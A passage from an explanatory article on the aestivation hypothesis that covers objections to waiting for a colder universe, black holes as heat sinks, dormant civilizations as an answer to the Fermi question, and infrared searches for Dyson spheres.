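| 1 | 9.7 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 9.7 |

When the bath cools by a small amount ΔT, the owner can erase only about (C/2k ln 2)(ΔT/T)² bits. Halving ΔT doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each, so the total from the later rounds halves. An owner that runs its engine continuously gets only the first round. After that, its heat flows into a bath almost as warm as the reservoir, so the engine gets almost no work out of it.

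### Walling off part of the sky

Bennett and colleagues think that even a civilization whose store has reached a single temperature can put off waiting. It can build a large, empty container from inert, insulating matter. The radiation inside is at the same temperature as the sky, but it is walled in, so it counts as a second reservoir. The civilization can run an engine between its warm store and the container until their temperatures are equal, then build another container.

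This does not reduce what the civilization can do later, because it still controls the heat. It could not recover heat released into the open sky, and Bennett and colleagues compare releasing it there to eating the seed corn.

They conclude that a civilization gains by waiting only once it has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop heat from flowing wastefully within that matter or into space. It must also have used up all the disequilibrium within that matter, perhaps after aeons of computing. Until then, it can be active without losing any of the later gain.

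The containers would have to be enormous. At today's temperature, the background radiation in one cubic metre has an entropy of about two billion bits, and warming it to twice that temperature makes room for another 15 billion. The one-watt agent in the earlier example erases 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second. To store a year of that entropy, it would need a cubic box 4,200 kilometres on each side, wider than the Moon. At one gram per square metre, the walls would weigh about a hundred million tonnes, while the fuel to supply one watt for a year would weigh about a third of a microgram if its mass were converted perfectly into energy. The agent could reuse the box once the background radiation had cooled, but it would do far better to gather a little more fuel and release the heat.

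### Friction and refrigeration

In an appendix, Bennett and colleagues object that Sandberg and colleagues treat error correction as the only source of entropy in computing. The most physically realistic models, called Brownian computers, also produce entropy through the friction described earlier, so a computer has a best speed. At half or twice that speed, each step produces 25 per cent more entropy. A civilization that is short of negentropy rather than hardware should therefore use it at a definite rate, instead of saving it all for a colder era.

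The appendix also disputes the claim that cooling something below the temperature of its surroundings always wastes energy. Suppose a battery powers an ideal heat pump between two one-kilogram tanks of water, both at 330 kelvin. With about 12.6 kilojoules, the pump can cool one tank to 300 kelvin and warm the other to 363. An ideal engine running between the tanks can then return the same 12.6 kilojoules to the battery.

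A civilization can therefore keep its memory cold today to reduce errors, without waiting for a cold sky, and can in principle recover the energy it spent on cooling. Sandberg and colleagues also say that connecting a computer to the coldest available heat bath is most efficient. Bennett and colleagues reply that letting heat flow freely from a warm object to a cold one creates entropy that an engine could have avoided.

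### How far the objection goes

The objection depends on machines that waste nothing. Consider an agent that gives off 10^12 watts at about room temperature and stores the heat in an Earth mass of rock. The rock has ample capacity, since it would warm by only one kelvin every 190 million years. But at 300 kelvin, a bare surface the size of the Earth's would radiate about 2.3 × 10^17 watts. Just to limit the leak to the amount of heat it was adding, the agent would need insulation that let through no more than one part in 230,000 of that radiation. Any heat that escapes goes into a sky at today's temperature, and a sleeping agent would produce less of it. For real machines, part of the case for waiting would therefore still hold.

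Bennett and colleagues model the sky as a heat bath whose temperature falls on a fixed schedule, and leave out gravity, the finite size of atoms, and the bath's growing volume and falling pressure. They warn that the limits on heat exchange mentioned earlier could undermine their objection as well as the original argument. They don't know whether waiting would gain anything in a more realistic model, even for a civilization that already controlled all the matter it could reach.

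Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply. They helped with the model by email, but Bennett and colleagues say this was not an endorsement. Sandberg also confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly, which does not mean he agreed that the argument is wrong. There seems to be no detailed independent assessment of the dispute.

Within ordinary thermodynamics, the objection looks sound. A civilization can, in principle, act now without reducing what it can do later. That doesn't mean it could do most of its computing now, and a colder sky would still benefit anyone who has heat left to use by then.

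### Sleeping less and gathering more

According to this objection, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible has no reason to sleep and more reason to gather resources. Stars and hot gas are out of equilibrium with their surroundings, and their negentropy goes to waste if nobody controls them. Matter that has already reached a single temperature also becomes more useful as the sky cools, because an engine can then run on its heat. Until then, the civilization can use some of it to build containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, even the inert parts.

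The civilization also cannot put off gathering resources until after it sleeps, because cosmic expansion will isolate the Local Group long before the sky reaches its lowest temperature. Bennett and colleagues suggest, apparently in jest, that a civilization able to make dark matter could use it to store mass. Dark matter produces almost no entropy, so most of the universe's mass could stay in that form until the civilization converted it back.

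Before Bennett and colleagues published their objection, some readers had already seen a reason to gather resources. In a forum discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one commenter accepted its physics but argued that a sleeping civilization would still want to collect dust and round up stars before galaxies ejected them. Another pointed out that using today's starlight would not reduce how much anyone could compute later, since the light will escape anyway.

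The second point is especially useful to an agent that wants only to survive, because it can live on starlight and leave its stored fuel untouched. The smallest red dwarfs will still be shining when the sky stops cooling, so an agent beside one could stay awake throughout the wait.

An agent that wants only to survive has much less reason than the maximizer to collect inert matter. Suppose it has an Earth mass of rock at 300 kelvin and a sky at 3 kelvin. By the formula for W, a perfect engine could extract about 1.7 × 10^30 joules from the rock, enough to supply 10^12 watts for 54 billion years. This is an overestimate, because rock holds less heat per degree when it is very cold. The agent could get the same energy by fusing 2.7 trillion tonnes of hydrogen, less than half a billionth of the rock's mass, so it should gather hydrogen before warm rock. If it can convert mass into energy, the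 rock is itself a fuel, and its mass would yield far more energy than its heat.

The objection therefore barely changes how large a store a survival-only agent needs. An agent that wants the longest possible life might eventually use the heat in inert matter, while one that wants to survive until a distant fixed date could add a small reserve of better fuel, and both can stay awake.

### Black holes as cold sinks

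An agent that wants a cold place to dump its waste heat could use a large black hole instead of waiting for the sky to cool. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million suns and a temperature of roughly 10^−14 kelvin, far colder than the sky.

Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016), in *Life under a black sun*, calculate how much power a civilization could get from this difference. Life on Earth takes in energy from a hot Sun and gives off waste heat to a cold sky. They consider the reverse, in which the background radiation is the hot source and a black hole is the cold sink.

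Their largest design is a shell around the hole. Its outer surface absorbs background radiation at temperature T, an engine extracts work, and the inner surface radiates waste heat into the hole at temperature T_C. The hole bends light towards itself, so it absorbs radiation as if it were a sphere √27/2, or about 2.6, times as wide as its horizon. If that sphere has area S, and the shell is large enough to keep its outer surface close to T, the power is

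P = σS T_C³(T − T_C)

A warmer inner surface gets rid of heat faster but leaves the engine a smaller temperature difference. Power is greatest at T_C = ¾T, where P = (27/256)σST⁴, about 10.5 per cent of the radiation the hole would absorb without a shell.

At today's background temperature, a black hole of one solar mass would supply about 250 watts, and the one at the centre of the Milky Way about 4 × 10^15 watts. Opatrný and colleagues also consider the early universe, when the background temperature was 300 kelvin. A hole that absorbed radiation like a sphere the size of the Sun could then have supplied about 3 × 10^20 watts. According to *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole*, even this is much less than a star like the Sun emits.

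The supply would also fade quickly. It depends on the fourth power of the sky's temperature, so it falls by a factor of about 55 every 18 billion years. The central hole would supply less than 10^12 watts after about 37 billion years, and its total future supply could be about 6 × 10^32 joules. An agent that could convert mass to energy perfectly would get the same amount from a rock 16 kilometres across, without building a shell around the black hole.

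A planet could get some power without a shell. At the closest stable orbit around a non-spinning black hole, the hole covers 12 per cent of the sky. The planet's speed and the hole's gravity also make the radiation arriving from straight ahead about twice as hot. Opatrný and colleagues calculate that an Earth-sized planet could get about 200 megawatts there, and 6.7 gigawatts on a closer orbit around a hole that spins very fast. On a still closer orbit, like that of Miller's planet in the film *Interstellar*, incoming radiation would heat the surface to about 890 °C.

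An agent with its own fuel can use the black hole only as a heat sink. The one-watt agent could cover an Earth-sized planet on the closest stable orbit around a quiet, non-spinning black hole, radiate heat into the hole from 12 per cent of the surface, and shield that part from the rest of the sky. If we ignore relativistic effects on its radiation, it could run at about 0.005 kelvin today, using 0.0015 watts. In open space, with an Earth-sized radiator, it would take well over 100 billion years to get that cold.

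The shielding would be extremely difficult. Without it, the cold part of the surface would absorb nearly 200 megawatts from the background, so the shield would have to block all but about one part in 10^11 of that power. The planet would also need to stay in orbit and avoid any gas falling into the hole.

Black holes also work as cold sinks only for a limited time. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a hole of a billion solar masses will become warmer than the background in 520 billion years. If the background cools by a factor of 2.7 every 18 billion years, the figure is closer to 700 billion. After that, as Opatrný and colleagues note, the hole gives off more heat than it absorbs, so anyone nearby again has a warm source and a cold sky. The hole would eventually release the energy of the agent's waste heat as Hawking radiation, but for the Milky Way's central hole this would take about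 10^87 years.

For the one-watt agent, the fuel saved by using the black hole is very small compared with the danger and effort of getting there. If the agent can convert mass perfectly into energy, staying where it is and letting the sky cool uses about six kilograms more fuel than going to the hole.

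## Dormant civilizations as an explanation for the silence of the sky

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so settlers averaging a thousandth of the speed of light could cross it in 100 million years, less than a hundredth of its age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of anyone, and the Fermi question is why. Sandberg and colleagues divide the usual answers into three groups: we are alone, aliens exist somewhere else, or they are here without our noticing. In the aestivation hypothesis, which belongs to the last group, early civilizations took control of our part of the universe and are now asleep, waiting for it to cool.

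### The six assumptions

The hypothesis needs six things to be true:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. Some of them aestivate.
6. Aestivation is almost invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues use estimates of when planets formed to argue that civilizations could have arisen long before ours. They think a billion-year lead would be plenty of time to take over the local supercluster. The main doubt is whether any civilization had that lead. Intelligence may be so rare that none arose within reach before us, or something may have held it back everywhere until about now. Either would answer the Fermi question without dormant civilizations.

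The aestivation hypothesis relies on the self-copying probes described in *Eternity in six hours* for wide expansion. It needs that expansion because a civilization that lay dormant at home would not explain why we see no others that chose not to wait. Nobody has built a self-copying probe of this kind. If nobody can, distance keeps civilizations apart, which would also explain the silence without any dormant civilizations.

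Sandberg and colleagues treat each civilization as what Bostrom calls a singleton, meaning that its highest level of decision-making can settle internal conflicts. A young civilization with dangerous technology may need this to survive, so those that last would tend to have it. Colonists could carry binding instructions that hold after they lose contact with home. But in a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that groups that use matter and energy now will outgrow groups that save them. If so, a small faction that broke the agreement could spread. Sandberg and colleagues assume very good, though not perfect, coordination, and they admit that this is hard to judge.

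Sandberg and colleagues expect civilizations to be able to defend their territory because a defender can stockpile far more at home than an attacker can transport. Two mature civilizations that met would be evenly matched, since each could call on help only from as far away as its signals had reached. A defender could also threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving an invader with nothing to gain. That threat would not deter an attacker who doesn't want the resources. They give the example of a civilization devoted to reducing suffering that meets one planning to maintain a great deal of it.

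The aestivation hypothesis holds that some civilizations lie dormant because waiting would let them do enormously more computing, a gain that Bennett and colleagues dispute. Even if the gain is real, dormancy among only some civilizations is not enough to explain the silence. If nine in ten slept, the tenth could still fill the sky with visible activity. The sleepers would have to stop the others, so the explanation also depends on coordination and defence.

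A dormant civilization would use almost no energy, so it could sit unnoticed in the outskirts of a galaxy without trying to hide. But a civilization that values matter enough to wait a trillion years to use it should also want to keep it from escaping, and that work might be visible.

### Guards against the impatient

Sandberg and colleagues accept that one unusual civilization, or one group within it, is enough to break an explanation that relies on everyone behaving alike. They reply that dormant civilizations can enforce rules while they sleep. They would leave machines on watch to stop their own members from starting early, and to stop invaders and newcomers from wasting resources. One likely rule is a ban on launching self-copying probes for large-scale colonization. If we live inside a large, old territory guarded this way, it would look to us as if every civilization had agreed to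 keep quiet.

The guards must last for more than a trillion years. Sandberg and Armstrong's proposal to slowly increase the number of backup copies would suit them well, since it takes little matter. It is less clear what the guards should forbid. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that Sandberg and colleagues treat the loss of starlight as too small to be worth preventing. If so, sleepers would seem to have little reason to care if someone else enclosed a few stars and used their light.

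A dormant civilization might fear that a newcomer using starlight could later burn matter or build weapons. But if its guards waited for this to happen, they would tolerate Dyson spheres, and astronomers should be able to find some. The hypothesis explains an empty sky only if the guards step in before a newcomer has done any harm.

That makes our own existence harder to explain. The simplest policy would be to prevent young civilizations from arising, but Sandberg and colleagues note that we would then not be here. The guards must therefore either limit a young civilization's technology or eventually bring it into their own system. A forum commenter asked why they would wait, when they could have destroyed humanity centuries ago by diverting a small asteroid. Another replied that nobody would then be left to ask the question. This explains why we don't find ourselves among the victims, but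 not why any guards would wait so long.

A third commenter suggested that the sleepers might be generous. If extra computing is worth less and less to them, they could give up a trillionth of their resources and let newcomers live undisturbed within limits. This fits what we see, but it adds a seventh assumption, about the sleepers' motives.

In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues imagine sleepers sending forces against a young civilization that holds a region of radius r. The forces arrive in numbers that grow with the square of time, as the call for help spreads. According to the footnote, the young civilization can resist for a time proportional to r^(2/3). The resources needed for the attack then grow as r², while the value of the region grows as r³, so the smallest civilizations are the least worth attacking.

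The exponent appears to be inverted. If the defenders' strength is proportional to the volume they hold, they can destroy attackers at a rate proportional to r³. Attackers arrive at a rate proportional to t², so they break through when t² is proportional to r³, or t to r^(3/2). The resources needed to remove a newcomer then grow as r^4.5, faster than the value, so guards should act while the newcomer is small. On this version of the model, removing humanity now would take far fewer resources than removing it after it had spread to other stars.

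If the sleepers have left guards, an agent that wants only to survive has a strong reason not to gather resources on a cosmic scale. Wiblin and Harris warn that breaking the sleepers' rules "might be our last action as a species". Living quietly on one planet's fuel would be much less likely to provoke the guards than launching self-copying probes.

### What a hoarder should be doing

Another commenter in the forum discussion argued that losses that are small compared with the gain from waiting are still astronomical, so sleepers should be gathering stars and gas. Sandberg and colleagues answer that most losses of ordinary matter are too small to justify large-scale engineering. Preventing heavy stars from collapsing into black holes would save more than capturing starlight, but it would noticeably reduce bursts of star formation and the number of heavy blue-white stars. Galaxies with intense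 bursts of star formation are well known, so nobody seems to be preventing these collapses there.

Galaxies also lose gas and stars when they collide. To avoid a collision, a galaxy would have to change its speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second. Sandberg and colleagues say this would use 3.5 per cent of the galaxy's mass even with the best possible rocket. More than 95 per cent of that mass is dark matter. They therefore conclude that a civilization able to burn only ordinary matter would use up nearly all of its supply, and should let the collision happen.

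But their rocket formula gives 0.1 per cent or less for that speed. The manoeuvre would then use only about 2 per cent of the ordinary matter, and might be worthwhile. The manoeuvre would be hard to miss, because burning 0.1 per cent of a galaxy of 10^12 solar masses over a billion years would release as much power as 15 trillion Suns.

Sandberg and colleagues infer from the absence of such engineering that the surveyed universe contains no sleepers who value total mass-energy, including dark matter, and act to keep it. Assuming the lower expenditure, the same absence also counts against sleepers who hoard ordinary matter, if they can convert mass into energy perfectly. No one has seen galaxies being pulled together against the expansion of space either, which would be just as conspicuous.

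They conclude that any sleepers near us are either local, with little or no interest in matter outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or spread across the universe without caring whether their territories stay in contact. Only sleepers that spread could explain silence across the whole sky, because local ones would have no guards to keep distant galaxies quiet.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Something should be suppressing the processes that permanently eject matter from galaxies and clusters, or some bound structures should be heavier than standard cosmology predicts for their size. Neither test would be conclusive. An unexpectedly heavy cluster might mean that the cosmological model is wrong, and a galaxy full of dormant civilizations could look entirely natural if most losses are too small to be worth preventing.

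### Searches around nearby stars

Most searches look for active civilizations. A Dyson sphere must shed the energy it collects, and at ordinary temperatures it would glow in the infrared. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) looked for this glow around stars up to about 16,000 light years away. It set only weak limits on structures that cover a small part of a star, because dusty young stars look similar.

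Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years, or one in 60,000 of the stars in the Milky Way. They found seven red dwarfs that seemed too bright in the infrared. If Dyson spheres were responsible, they would have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and radiate 7 to 17 per cent as much power as their stars. In the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars. They found nothing unusual about the stars themselves, and those whose spectra they examined showed no sign of being young.

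The excess infrared light probably comes from galaxies behind the stars. At the wavelengths where the excess appears, the survey telescope, WISE, blurs together objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. Radio observations had already traced one star's excess to an active galaxy behind it. For the other nine stars, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the infrared source's position with the star's and searched deeper archive images. They found significant contamination in two cases, weaker evidence of it in five, and no obvious sign in two.

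Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the stars. Each has a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky, and billions of light years behind it, that accounts for the excess. Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of contamination for one of these stars. Only one of the ten candidates now has no evidence against it, and the Webb result suggests that this lack of evidence is only weak support for it.

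Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies close behind a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE can appear to have detected a faint star at those wavelengths when the light comes from a bright galaxy behind it. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have removed many of these cases, but they consider it entirely possible that dusty galaxies explain all seven original candidates.

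### Searches of whole galaxies

A civilization that had spread through a galaxy might change its overall light. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using each galaxy's brightness in 24 wavelength bands. They then tested whether adding a swarm of Dyson spheres to the model improved the fit. To see what they could detect, they added artificial swarms of different sizes to the data in a total of 1,419 cases.

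No swarm was needed to explain the observations of any of the 129 galaxies. At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight. With no detections among N galaxies, the upper limit is about 3/N, which is 2.3 per cent for 129 galaxies. The limit here is slightly higher because the method would miss some swarms.

The table compares this search with three others. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives a stronger limit for many more galaxies, but Curtis and colleagues point out that it assumes a standard brightness instead of measuring each galaxy's brightness. It also leaves out galaxies that look like starbursts or active nuclei, some of which could contain a civilization. The entries for the two older searches, by Griffith and colleagues in 2015 and Lacki in 2016, follow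 Curtis and colleagues' descriptions.

| Search | Sample | Waste heat it looked for | Share of starlight a civilization must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 infrared sources | Warm | 50–80% |
| Lacki | About 3 million galaxies | Just above the background temperature | All of it |
| *WISE/CatWISE Constraints* | About 20,000 galaxies | 150–600 K | 1.7–2.9%, by its own estimate |
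| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | Above about 100 K | 4–5% in ellipticals, about 20% in spirals |

These results are evidence against galaxy-scale civilizations that use their energy now, but they provide almost no evidence about dormant ones. Even an awake survivor would be far too faint to detect. A structure that collected a tenth of a red dwarf's light would handle up to about 10^24 watts, a trillion times what the 10^12-watt agent uses. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, could confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years.

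A civilization that conserves energy might also run too cold for the warm searches to detect. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that the temperature depends on what is scarce. If building material is scarce, a civilization would keep its structures small and warm. If it has to make its energy last over cosmic time, it would spread its computers out and run them much colder. Their waste heat would then appear as a large, faint halo at submillimetre wavelengths, even if the civilization used only a small part of a star's light. These wavelengths lie between those covered by the warm searches and by Lacki's search for completely enclosed galaxies. Only an active civilization would produce such a halo, because a dormant one would give off hardly any heat.

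The searches do show how far the guards would have to reach. Lacki's search covered galaxies like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years, and we see the most distant of them as they were about two billion years ago. If sleepers from our neighbourhood had spread at half the speed of light, they would have had to set out about 5.5 billion years ago, before the Earth formed, to be guarding those galaxies at the time we see them. That is much longer than the billion-year lead that Sandberg and colleagues consider sufficient for the supercluster. Alternatively, several sleeping civilizations could each guard some of the galaxies, provided they all enforced similar rules.

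### Whether we are simply alone

Sandberg also proposed a simpler answer with Drexler and Ord. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the silence is not surprising. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor can hide the chance that one or more is tiny.

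Sandberg explains this to Wiblin and Harris by multiplying nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the middle value, there is one civilization per billion stars, or 300 in the Milky Way, and the chance of finding none is about one in 10^130. But if each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the chance of finding none is about 14 per cent, because the product is often far below its average.

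When the three researchers drew values at random from published estimates, they found about an 8 per cent chance that we are alone in the visible universe and a 20 to 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Sandberg notes that mostly optimists wrote those estimates. The chance that we are alone rises when the calculation allows for how little anyone knows about the origin of life. He adds that an empty sky should mainly lower our estimates of how often life and intelligence arise, which are the most uncertain factors, and that it is only weak evidence that civilizations die young.

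This answer requires only that we be ignorant about biology, whereas the aestivation hypothesis needs all six of its assumptions to hold and the sleeping civilizations' guards to leave us alone. We would expect a quiet sky under either explanation, so the silence gives little reason to prefer the aestivation hypothesis.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest one argument for their hypothesis. Under the "Self-Indication Assumption", each of us should reason as if we had been picked at random from all possible observers, which favours universes with many observers. A universe whose civilizations save their resources for later could have far more observers than one whose civilizations use them early. But the assumption is controversial, and a rival rule, under which we reason as if picked only from observers who actually exist, leads to gloomier conclusions about humanity's future. If Bennett and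 colleagues are right that early activity need not reduce later computing, a universe whose civilizations are active early could also have just as many observers.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. To explain why humanity seems to have appeared early, given that many stars will last for trillions of years, they propose that "loud" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent newcomers from arising there. Anyone like us must therefore appear early, before these civilizations fill the universe, and in a region they have not reached. If they expand at close to the speed of light, we would see one only shortly before it arrived.

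Their model suggests that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilizations, which neither expand nor change much, could also exist. But we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have been active in our galaxy only if no more than about one in 10,000 ever becomes loud.

Under this model, a survival-only agent could not assume that a quiet sky meant it was safe. If it stayed at home, it would be in the path of whoever arrived first. Sleepers would be an in-between case, since they expand like loud civilizations but leave their territory looking natural. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar scenario, in which civilizations expand more slowly and change their regions only subtly. They predict that the borders of those regions would appear as long circular arcs across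 the sky.
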